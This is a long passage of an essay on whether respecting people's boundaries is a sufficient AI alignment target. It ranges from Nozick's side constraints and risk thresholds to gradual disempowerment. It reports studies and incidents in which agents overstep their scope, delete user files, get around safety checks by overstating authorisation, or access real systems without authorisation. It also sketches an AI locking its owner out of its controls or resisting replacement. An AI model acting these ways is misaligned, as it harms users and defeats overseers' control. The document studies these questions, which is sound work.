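Agreement on what counts as a violation would not settle what the AI should do about violations. Suppose a gang has hidden its tools in a locked shed that belongs to Ben, who knows nothing about it and isn't answering his phone. Tonight the gang will use the tools to break into five houses. Only the AI can act in time, by opening the shed and removing the tools.

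Nozick discussed this kind of choice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as side constraints on each agent's own acts, and contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", under which each agent should minimise the total number of violations, whoever commits them. An AI under a side constraint stays out of Ben's shed and may only warn people or call the police, while one that minimises violations breaks in.

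If break-ins are so bad, it seems strange to refuse to commit one that would prevent five others. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Nozick answered that people are separate individuals, each with only one life. The five householders gain from the break-in and its victim loses, but there is no larger person who gains overall.

The case for side constraints is stronger when the AI may be mistaken. Suppose it acts on tip-offs that are right one time in four. Each break-in then prevents 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 burglaries on average, so an AI that minimises violations still goes in. After a hundred tip-offs, it has broken into a hundred sheds belonging to innocent people, found nothing in about 75 of them, and prevented about 125 burglaries. The AI has then committed more burglaries than anyone else in town, although the total is about 25 lower than if it had done nothing.

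A side constraint also needs careful wording, because "make sure you don't commit violations" can mean several things.

| Rule | What the AI does about Ben's shed | Where the rule can lead |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise everyone's violations | Breaks in | Searching every shed in town, if that prevents more break-ins than it takes |
| Minimise your own violations over time | Stays out | Committing one violation now to avoid committing several later |
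| Commit a violation only if it prevents far more | Depends on the ratio | Acting on a mistaken estimate of what it would prevent |
| Commit no violation in the act you are choosing now | Stays out | Allowing any number of violations by others |

An AI that minimises its own violations could be dangerous, because it would commit one now to avoid committing several later. Suppose the warehouse AI expects its owner to order it next month to flatten five houses, and expects that it won't be able to refuse. To minimise its violations, it should lock her out of its controls today, because that is one violation instead of five. D’Alessandro describes a more extreme version, in which an AI that considers creating new people wrong exterminates or disables humanity before anyone can use it for that purpose. Several philosophers defend the principle that a person should commit one rights violation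 now if she would otherwise commit more herself later. The AI might also regard its later versions' acts as its own, which would give it a reason to resist replacement.

The rule about the present act avoids this, because it forbids a violation now even to prevent any number of later ones. The AI would leave its owner's controls alone and try to refuse when the order came. But the rule does not require the AI to plan ahead, so the AI might take on commitments that leave it with no permissible option.

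Even under that rule, the AI may prefer a world in which others commit fewer violations. D'Alessandro expects it to pursue this by whatever means its rules allow, including persuasion so skilled that it is hard to tell from manipulation. Dalrymple's night watchman is designed to prevent violations by others, so its designers couldn't rely on side constraints alone.

### Trucks past the fence

Nearly everything an AI does has some chance of violating a boundary. D'Alessandro points out that a ban on every act with any chance of causing serious harm would leave an AI unable to act. Allowing acts whose risk is below some threshold would avoid this, but he objects that any threshold is arbitrary and that people will sometimes have good reason to call it too high or too low.

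A risk threshold for single acts lets risks add up, as does a limit on each separate plan in Dalrymple's approach. Suppose each truck that passes Ana's house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking her fence, and the AI may do anything with a risk below 1 in 1,000. Every trip is allowed, but at 200 trips a day, the trucks make 73,000 trips a year and break the fence about seven times. If the limit applies to the whole year's trips instead, the AI can send only ten trucks that year.

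Most people would choose neither rule, and would instead let the trucks run and have the firm pay for the fence. Nozick, who also pictured a line around each person, considered whether others may cross it if they compensate the person inside. He worried that people would live in fear if anyone could assault them and pay afterwards. Compensation is fine for a broken fence but useless to Ana if a truck kills her. A workable rule therefore has to rank violations by how bad they are, which requires at least a partial account of what matters to people.

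The AI needs such a scale when every option is over the threshold. If a truck's brakes fail and it can hit either Ana's fence or the porch where she is sitting, both options are forbidden, and the threshold gives the AI no reason to prefer the fence. D'Alessandro makes the same point with a choice between a thousand deaths and human extinction. He quotes the philosopher Mitchell Barrington, who says a better theory should forbid acts that are likely enough to violate a duty, whatever good they would do, but let benefits justify small risks. It should also require any violations to be as mild as possible, take account of small probabilities and put more important duties first. D'Alessandro reports that no theory has yet won wide acceptance.

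Shared values are easier to specify than respect for boundaries when it comes to risk. An AI that cared about what people care about could weigh seven broken fences against a year of deliveries, and it would steer the truck into the fence without a separate rule. But it might also do something much worse to Ana if it judged the benefit to others large enough.

D'Alessandro's paper is of limited use on this question because he assumes that developers can give an AI whatever principles they choose, and he doesn't examine boundaries as such. He asks whether the resulting AI would be safe, and concludes that a plausible set of rules against harm may not prevent disaster, even if the AI follows them faithfully. He thinks libertarian theories about self-ownership, the closest in his survey to boundaries, may avoid some of the problems.

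### Tests of whether AI agents keep within limits

Whether developers can teach an AI to stay within limits is partly an empirical question. Since 2025, AI agents have been able to edit files, send messages and run commands for their users, and several research groups have tested whether they do more than the user allowed. Most of the tests concern the user's own files rather than other people's property, but deleting a user's file without permission also violates a boundary. Least authority, which gives an agent only the access its task requires, can't always prevent such violations, because many tasks require access to more than the agent ought to change.

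Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave programming agents harmless requests in 500 scenarios, for about 7,500 runs in all. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and another looks old but holds the only copy of some passwords. Three of the four products tested deleted the password file.

The table shows how often each product did something out of scope when running three models that all four products could use.

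| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands asks the user before continuing, and it completed slightly more of its tasks than the others. The same Claude model went out of scope about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Much of the restraint therefore came from the surrounding software rather than from what the model had learned.

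Qu and colleagues also ran 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user permitted. In Claude Code with GLM-4.6, the agent went out of scope in 17.1 per cent of runs without the statement and in none with it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the statement raised the rate from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent. When they varied other features of the scenarios as well, the effect for GLM-4.6 fell to 2.6 percentage points. A person reviewed 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those flagged by the automatic checks were fine, so the rates are probably somewhat too high.

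Agents overstep much more often when the instructions are vague. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, based 69 tasks on real incidents and documented software behaviour. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action and its target and whether a mistake could spread. Five combinations of agent and model then worked without asking for confirmation. In 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary. Signs that a mistake would do widespread damage hardly made them more reluctant to act. Only one version in 32 was fully explicit, so these rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

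Pochampally's results suggest that explicit rules make a large difference. When a written policy settled the matter, three models chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97 per cent of the time. Without such a policy, ten models judged proposed actions and then carried out similar tasks with simulated tools. All ten chose to ask less often in the tasks than in their judgements. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5 per cent of its judgements but only 4.2 per cent of its tasks. Pochampally can't tell what caused the drop, because the tasks differed from the judgements in several ways, including that the models had to work out the action themselves.

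Pochampally also describes AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks built from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. The agents tested exceeded their authority in 10.5 to 26.6 per cent of runs, and ordinary pressure to finish the task led to this more often than malicious instructions did.

So agents follow explicit limits much better than limits they have to infer. This supports the idea that an AI can follow a written boundary, but counts against the idea that boundaries are obvious from outside. None of these studies compares teaching boundaries with teaching values, which is what the argument from simplicity is about. They also leave out most of what makes Ana's case hard, such as persuasion, slow changes to her preferences, and a gate across land she doesn't own.

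### What Anthropic found in its own models

Agents don't always keep to limits they know about. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour in tests, Anthropic said that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If so, a clearer definition of the boundary would not have helped.

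In September, Anthropic reported that the next version, Mythos 5.1, was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints. However, it was somewhat more willing than another recent model, Claude Opus 5, to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. While monitoring its own use of the model, Anthropic also caught it working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, which could still mean up to 1,000 cases in every ten million, and the figure includes only the cases Anthropic detected.

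Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the best-documented incident, in which the AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

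That is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 per cent. Testers had asked the model to break into something, and it was running without its usual safeguards, so the figure doesn't show how often the released versions trespass during ordinary tasks such as booking a train.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four other incidents, from tests by a different evaluator, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated has less reason to look for boundaries, so these cases partly reflect false information. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.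 Most of those records may have come from settings where the model couldn't reach a real system, so four in 481 million should not be read as an incident rate. An earlier search had missed one of the four.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists less serious cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that these had minimal effects. Getting around the restriction closely resembles trespass, because the model found a way past a barrier that somebody had put up.

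### From these tests to much stronger systems

Even perfect scores would leave a good deal of uncertainty about the same system's error rate. If an agent makes no mistakes in 500 independent runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, using the standard estimate of three divided by the number of runs. At that rate, an AI that made a million such decisions a day would commit about 6,000 violations. The estimate also assumes that real decisions resemble the test scenarios.

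That assumption is doubtful for a much stronger system. Qu and colleagues could check only the boundaries they had listed before each run, but a stronger AI may find ways to cross boundaries that nobody thought to list. It may also recognise tests more reliably, and Anthropic already measures how often its models show awareness of being tested. An agent that keeps to its limits because it has little to gain by breaking them may behave differently once it could take a whole company or city.

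Bad results are more informative than good ones. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that methods with no sign of success on current models will work on later ones. By that standard, respect for boundaries has passed an early test when people write down the limits, but has done poorly when the AI has to find them.

### Three other modest targets

Corrigibility is another proposal that asks for less than shared values. It is probably the smallest target, because a corrigible AI needs to know who may correct it or switch it off but not what falls within each person's domain. It guards against the AI's mistakes but not against harmful orders from the people in charge of it. If the owner tells a corrigible warehouse AI to flatten Ana's house, it may do so, whereas an AI that respects boundaries would refuse. The two targets combine well if correcting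 the AI never counts as violating its own boundary.

An advantage of requiring AI to obey the law is that the rules already exist, along with courts that have long experience with easements, threats and fraud. But laws vary from country to country, some are unjust, and many were written for people. For example, the Ninth Circuit had to decide whether Perplexity's Assistant was a person or a tool before it could apply a hacking statute. A very persuasive AI might also get the law changed in its favour.

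Barak defends a third target, compliance with a written specification. Where the text is clear, the AI should follow it precisely. Elsewhere it should follow the spirit in a way ordinary people, like those on a jury, would find reasonable, and appeal to higher values only to fill gaps. He notes that American laws and regulations run to hundreds of thousands of pages and thinks a complex system needs that much detail. He also admits that nobody yet knows how to make an AI comply this reliably.

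Barak acknowledges that this approach has a drawback. Such an AI would not act like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 went against procedure and treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, or like John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery. Barak would rather leave it to humans to write the rules and decide when to break them. This does not settle who writes the specification, and he concedes that someone could write one instructing the AI to cause maximum harm.

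A specification can include rules about boundaries, so Barak's target and Critch's can be combined. Alignment targets differ in how an AI would decide whether to open the gate across Ana's lane. A corrigible AI opens it if the people in charge tell it to, and a law-abiding one if a court finds that Ana has a right of way. An AI that follows a specification opens it if the specification has a rule for opening such gates, or if the AI expects a jury to find the gate unreasonable. An AI that respects boundaries opens it only if someone has already decided that the lane is part of Ana's domain.

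## Whether respect for boundaries would be enough

Suppose every powerful AI always stayed out of people's protected domains unless they let it in. Humanity might then be safe from extinction, but Ana could still end up with a gate across her lane. Whether that is enough depends on what people want the target to achieve. Dalrymple makes the most precise claim that it would be enough, and his claim concerns only survival.

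### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Dalrymple, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, called his claim the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. "Deontic" means that it concerns prohibitions and duties rather than what makes a world good. His plan relies on a formal model of the world. A trajectory is one course of events in that model over a limited time, and a feature gives each trajectory a score of 0 at best and a negative number otherwise. For example, a feature might be minus the number of people an AI's machines injure.

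The hypothesis is that there is a set of features which people can understand and which also meets two conditions. If all the features are near 0, people can be reasonably confident that humanity will very probably avoid an existential catastrophe. It must also be feasible, with high probability, to bring them all to 0 using technology within the reach of science. For small numbers ε and δ, the first condition says roughly:

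If *fᵢ*(trajectory) ≥ −ε for every feature *i*, then P(existential safety) ≥ 1 − δ

In a comment on *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare-bones morality*, Dalrymple called the boundaries approach his current best hope for deontic sufficiency. He was looking for a condition weaker than everything people would endorse on full reflection but strong enough to guarantee that nobody kills everyone. He thought it plausible that a natural condition like this exists, because there is a great deal of room between those two extremes.

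According to an account of his view quoted in *Safety first*, a post about the hypothesis, he concedes that respect for boundaries would protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer. A tumour grows inside the person's Markov blanket, so an AI that removed it uninvited would cross the boundary it was meant to preserve. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year, but humanity has survived it so far, so this concession doesn't refute a claim about humanity's survival.

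Dalrymple also limits the claim in time. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that he proofread, reports that he was optimistic about finding conditions that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. His analogy was that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. If the list of features leaves out something with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each week, the risk is about 0.4 per cent over four weeks but about 65 per cent over twenty years. The limit of a few weeks fits badly with Dalrymple's suggestion that the top-level system might run for decades.

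He described the plan as a stopgap and wrote that in the long run people would need something like more ambitious value learning. In March 2024 he added a note that his later programme thesis had made the draft largely outdated.

The hypothesis is only that some suitable set of features exists, so a loss that boundaries miss doesn't disprove it. Dalrymple can add a feature to cover the loss, as he did when he asked for a baseline minimum of good things, such as resources that keep everyone at their previous standard of living or better. But each addition brings the list closer to a full account of human values, which the minimal target was meant to avoid. Additions also make it harder to bring every feature to 0 at once. Kolly and Segerie expect the conditions to conflict most of the time, so people would have to bargain over them.

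### Surrounded by closed land

Ana's lane is the simplest example of a loss that occurs without anyone crossing a boundary. Nozick noticed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that if private owners held all the roads, a rich enemy could trap someone by buying the land around them.

Suppose four plots surround a woman's house. If one AI buys all four and closes them, it has trapped her. If four separate AIs each buy and close one plot, she is just as stuck, but it is hard to say which act wrongs her, because no single closure would have trapped her if the other plots had stayed open. For the same reason, a side constraint against trapping people wouldn't forbid any of the four acts. Blaming whoever closes last would give every owner a reason to close early.

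Some legal systems avoid the question of blame. German law lets the owner of a plot with no access to a road demand a way across a neighbour's land in return for payment. An AI could follow such a rule while knowing almost nothing about Ana's values, since it only has to accept that people need to be able to leave their land. But the rule covers only road access, and she may also need a bank, a doctor and a network connection, whose providers may refuse her.

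### Air and sunlight

Blocking sunlight is harder to count as a violation than polluting the air in someone's lungs, because nobody owns sunlight before it arrives. Suppose an AI stays more than a million kilometres from everyone and builds solar collectors in space that intercept a tenth of the light on its way to Earth. A planet's temperature varies with the fourth root of the power it absorbs, so Earth's would fall to 0.9^(1/4), or 97.4 per cent, of its former value. Measured from space, that temperature is about 255 kelvin, so the planet would cool by about 6.6 degrees even before ice and clouds reacted. Harvests would fail with cooling of that size, which is roughly how much colder the coldest part of the last ice age was than today.

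If taking sunlight counts as a violation, then building a block of flats that shades the garden next door does too, so the rule must specify how much sunlight can be taken. Economists call harm that a deal causes to people outside it an externality. *From Cancer to AI Alignment* (2026) treats alignment as minimising externalities between humans and AI systems. It argues that economics can't define the term without contradicting its own assumption that people are rational, and it instead bases its definition on how a healthy body keeps its internal conditions steady.

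Requiring conditions to stay steady works well for air and climate. People can write down the range of temperatures in which crops grow, just as they can set a noise limit of 80 decibels. Dalrymple's separate conditions for clean air and clean water are of this kind, and they reintroduce only a little shared value, that human bodies should keep working. But each limit has to apply to all AIs and people combined, so somebody has to decide how much of the total each may use.

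### An economy that stops

In the case from *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, an AI runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to, and then stops. The commenter who raised the case concluded more broadly that no finite list of prohibitions would ensure humanity's survival. The compiler calls a broken promise theft because someone who makes a promise gives the other person a piece of themselves, and the other person plans around it.

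The case alone doesn't show that much, because one more rule would cover it. Suppose people have stored enough food for three months and would need five years to learn to farm without the AI. If the AI must give at least four years and nine months' notice before leaving, they can survive its departure, whether or not it promised them anything. To follow this rule, the AI has to know how long people would take to replace it, but not what they like to eat.

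The notice period has to get longer as people forget how to do the work themselves. After two generations, nobody alive may have run a power station, and the farmland may be covered by data centres. At that point no notice period might be long enough, so the rule would have to limit dependence beforehand or oblige the AI to stay. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a test for when dependence has gone too far. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. On this view, depending on machines for food is acceptable as long as people could still take the work back.

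### Land that belongs to whoever arrives first

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two fears about Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. One is that it will kill people, steal their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that it will gain power by whatever means and fill the future with things of no value. Respect for boundaries would remove the first fear but not the second.

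To test the second fear alone, Carlsmith imagines a group of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and spend their spare money on paperclips, which they stack in their own backyards. He thinks a liberal should no more object to this than to a neighbour who collects stamps or plays noise music. He uses the phrase "meddling preferences" for wishes about what others do in a space that is properly theirs.

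The group is also cleverer and better organised than everyone else. It acquires more and more through honest trade, until it is more powerful than all other groups combined. Other people still have backyards that are very large by today's standards, but most of the resources of the future become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of loss from murder or theft, because the distant galaxies were never ours. He compares it to two countries racing to settle an uninhabited territory without either invading the other.

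If unowned things go to whoever reaches them first, AIs could get most of them without taking anything from anybody, provided their equipment for claiming new territory grows faster than people's. Suppose the AIs start with 1 per cent of this equipment and double it every year, while people start with 99 per cent and double theirs every ten years. After ten years the AIs have about 84 per cent, and from then on they will get most of what is left.

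### The orangutan and the bad bargain

Supporters of voluntary cooperation expect trade to give people a share of what the AIs gain. A reader of the Foresight Institute's chapter on AI objected that voluntary interaction has been great for humans but not for orangutans, who don't participate well in society. The reader expects humans to end up in the orangutan's place, pushed aside in every way the rules permit. Being different doesn't guarantee a role, since human society has little use for orangutans even though they are good at things people can't do.

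The chapter addresses part of this. It says people are cruel to animals because there are no voluntary arrangements between species, and that people can still set up such arrangements with the minds they create. It also relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain by specialising and trading even if one is better at everything.

That principle shows that Ana can gain something from trade, but not that she can earn enough to live on. If a machine does ten times her work and costs 1 euro a day to run, nobody gains by paying her more than 10 cents a day. Her wage could be higher if machines were scarce and more valuable in other work, but AI firms can keep building more of them. With so low a wage, she would have to live on what she owns.

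Another objection is that people make systematic mistakes, so a trade they accept may still be bad for them. Suppose Ana owns a share in an AI company that will pay her 1,000 euros this year and 10 per cent more each year after that. An AI offers her 20,000 euros for it, explains all this honestly, and doesn't manipulate her. She accepts, although the share would have paid her about 164,000 euros over thirty years.

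She may have chosen well if she needed the money for an operation, but probably not if she spent it on a kitchen. To avoid bad bargains, an AI would have to tell these cases apart. The reader argues that anyone who knew how to do this in general would already have solved the key parts of the problem of human values, which voluntary cooperation was supposed to avoid.

The objection is right about judging individual trades, but an AI needs much less knowledge to follow rules about kinds of trade. It could let sellers cancel within a year, or refuse to buy anyone's last source of income. Such rules would have protected Ana if she spent the money on the kitchen, but would have got in her way if she needed it for the operation.

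### Gradual disempowerment

All these losses have a cause that someone could point to. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their civilisation without any such cause. Ammann, who wrote the revised thesis for Safeguarded AI, is a co-author.

The argument starts from the fact that companies and states have depended on the population, and so have stayed on good terms with it. In the United States, wages have made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Firms make what people want largely because workers have the money to buy it. States depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Harmful ideas were also limited, because an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them.

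If AI does the work, these pressures weaken together. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens. They expect that using one system to repair another will shift the problem between them. For example, if people lose their wages and the state supports them with taxes on AI firms, they depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

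No step in this process has to violate a boundary. The owners of the haulage firm replace its drivers with software because a competitor has already done so. Customers choose the cheaper firm, the ministry lets an AI draft its regulations because the drafts are better, and Ana spends her evenings with an AI companion because she enjoys it. They all consented to their own part in this without choosing the overall outcome. Carlsmith gives the general reason in an October 2024 lecture. Competition selects for power, because when competitors can give up some goodness for power, those who do are more likely to win.

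Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. Honest trade can lead from the first to the second. Suppose Ana lives on 30,000 euros a year in dividends and spends 10,000 of it on food and heating. Growth doubles her income to 60,000, and films, software and advice become almost free. If AI firms bid up the price of land and energy until her food and heating cost eight times as much, she needs 80,000 euros for those alone.

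Critch has a similar worry. In October 2024, explaining why he had turned to AI for healthcare, he described industries that gradually stop needing people and keep growing at the expense of what people need to live. He chose healthcare partly because that industry has to keep caring about human bodies.

### Replies to the argument

The most direct reply is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects movements and counter-movements, differences between countries, and trends that reverse. Kulveit and colleagues had considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and answered that companies made rich by AI would use their wealth to influence the state and public opinion.

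Jedlička's argument makes the smooth decline seem less likely, but he thinks the worst disruptions may come from conflicts that people start because they expect advanced AI. Both sides argue mostly by analogy, since neither can point to a past society that didn't need human labour.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power may end up with a few owners, executives and officials, but finds little argument that all humans would lose power if AIs do what their developers want. The dozens of people in charge of the leading companies and countries could stop competing so hard. This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it offers much less reassurance to Ana, who isn't one of those people.

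*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper proposing that AI agents act through corporations, considers the objection that these corporations would gather up the world's resources. It answers that governments can redistribute wealth and that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. That is true at the start, but Kulveit and colleagues dispute whether it will stay true, since people could go on voting while politicians rely on AI systems to tell them what the law is and how to change it.

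The law also matters because it often decides where a protected domain ends. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents may come to produce and enforce law as well as obey it, and that this could disempower people. If AI systems helped rewrite the law of easements, for instance, they could change people's boundaries without violating any. A target that requires an AI to respect whatever domain the law gives Ana therefore needs some protection for the process that makes the law. Critch's rule against interfering with people's ability to correct an AI might extend to interfering with that process.

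However, gradual disempowerment isn't an argument for every form of shared values. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough either, because each system could do its own task correctly while people gradually lost influence. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also treats this as a second problem that would remain even if alignment were solved, and knows of no good solution. An AI that wanted what people would want on reflection might do better because, unlike one that only respected boundaries, it would have a reason to warn them about their loss of influence or to turn down some of the work.

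### What the repairs put back

People who want to keep the smaller target can add to it. The table shows which of the losses each addition would prevent.

| Addition | The closed lane | The dimmed sun | The economy that stops | Slow loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed natural resources | Only if the guarantee includes a way out | Yes | Land and water, but not lost skills | No |
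| Ownership shares | If the owner will sell access | Only if people own the sunlight | If anyone still sells food | Slows it |
| Duty of rescue | In an emergency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Locke's proviso | If it covers passage | If it covers sunlight | No | Slows it |
| Freedom from domination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Guaranteeing people natural resources, as the resource term in Dalrymple's formula for a night watchman does, reintroduces the fewest value judgments. Someone has to list what a human body needs, but people who disagree about almost everything else would agree on most of that list. Promising everyone their previous standard of living goes further, and has the odd result of guaranteeing a millionaire a fortune while leaving a beggar in poverty. Avoiding this requires a view about fairness.

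Ownership shares, such as the equal claims on space that Peterson and colleagues borrow from Drexler, require a judgment about fairness only once, when someone decides who receives a share and how large it is. After that, the ordinary rules of property apply. But even owning most of the old wealth doesn't secure a share of the new. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned most of the land and had the political connections, but they largely missed out on the fortunes that industry created. Shares in AI companies would do better, provided that the state keeps protecting them when it no longer needs the shareholders.

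Adding a duty of rescue would require an AI to help someone in grave danger if it could do so easily. French and German law impose such a duty on everyone, while English law generally doesn't impose one on strangers. The duty requires more of powerful rescuers because they can easily help more people. A passer-by might save one child from drowning in a pond, but an AI that runs a large part of the economy could feed every hungry person and treat every willing cancer patient for a tiny fraction of its income. For such an AI, the duty would cover a large part of what people mean by benevolence, and the AI would need to know what counts as danger and what counts as help.

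John Locke held that people may claim things from nature if they leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition known as Locke's proviso. Taken strictly, it would stop the AIs from claiming most of space, since nobody arriving later would find as much. Nozick defended a weaker version, which allows someone to take a thing if nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed unowned. His version forbids someone to claim the only well in a desert and charge whatever he likes. But it would let the AIs claim the galaxies, because people who could never have reached them lose nothing. The two versions differ on whether people are entitled to a share of what they couldn't have used, which is again a question of fairness.

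Adding freedom from domination changes the target more than any other addition. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can be left alone and still not be free. A slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. By this standard, an AI that could flatten Ana's house dominates her even if it never would. Perfect respect for her boundaries would therefore not be enough, because her safety would still depend on the AI's good will.

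*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a related division by the philosopher Adam Bales, in which AI systems could actively exercise power over people, undermine their power to get what they want, or become the ones who mainly decide humanity's future. Respect for boundaries mostly prevents the first. The paper itself sets out how people might keep control over the things they care about without directly controlling AI. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) similarly argue that preserving people's long-term agency may be a sturdier standard for safe AI than following their intentions.

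These proposals restore one major value, that people should have a say over whatever has power over them, and leave out most of the others. An AI doesn't need to know whether Ana prefers gardens or travel to accept that she must be able to challenge it. But no AI can meet Pettit's standard by restraint alone. Courts, rival powers or its own design would have to make it unable to override her, and the Foresight Institute's account already depended on the same conditions.

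Carlsmith suggests starting from a trait he calls niceness instead of a list of rules. A nice agent gives other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake, though it doesn't have to adopt them. It leaves others alive and free, treats them with respect, and helps them on their own terms when it can easily do so. Such an AI would leave Ana's lane open because she wants to use it, even before anybody had decided who owns it, and would also tell her about the railway station.

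Niceness is a shared value, though a much smaller one than wanting everything people want. It would also be hard to rely on. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's view that niceness is specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and that AI systems won't have it by default in any form we would like. Carlsmith leaves that question open and argues that, either way, people should be nice to AI systems with different values and should probably give some of them a stake in the future.

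He also doesn't think niceness or liberal rules are sure to be enough. He can imagine a future in which everyone respects property, keeps the law and passes laws by democratic vote, but love, joy, beauty and even consciousness have disappeared. To prevent that, he says, agents who care about these things need enough power to keep them going. In the world of the paperclip-lovers, those agents are the people in the large backyards, so it matters how much they own and whether they can keep it.
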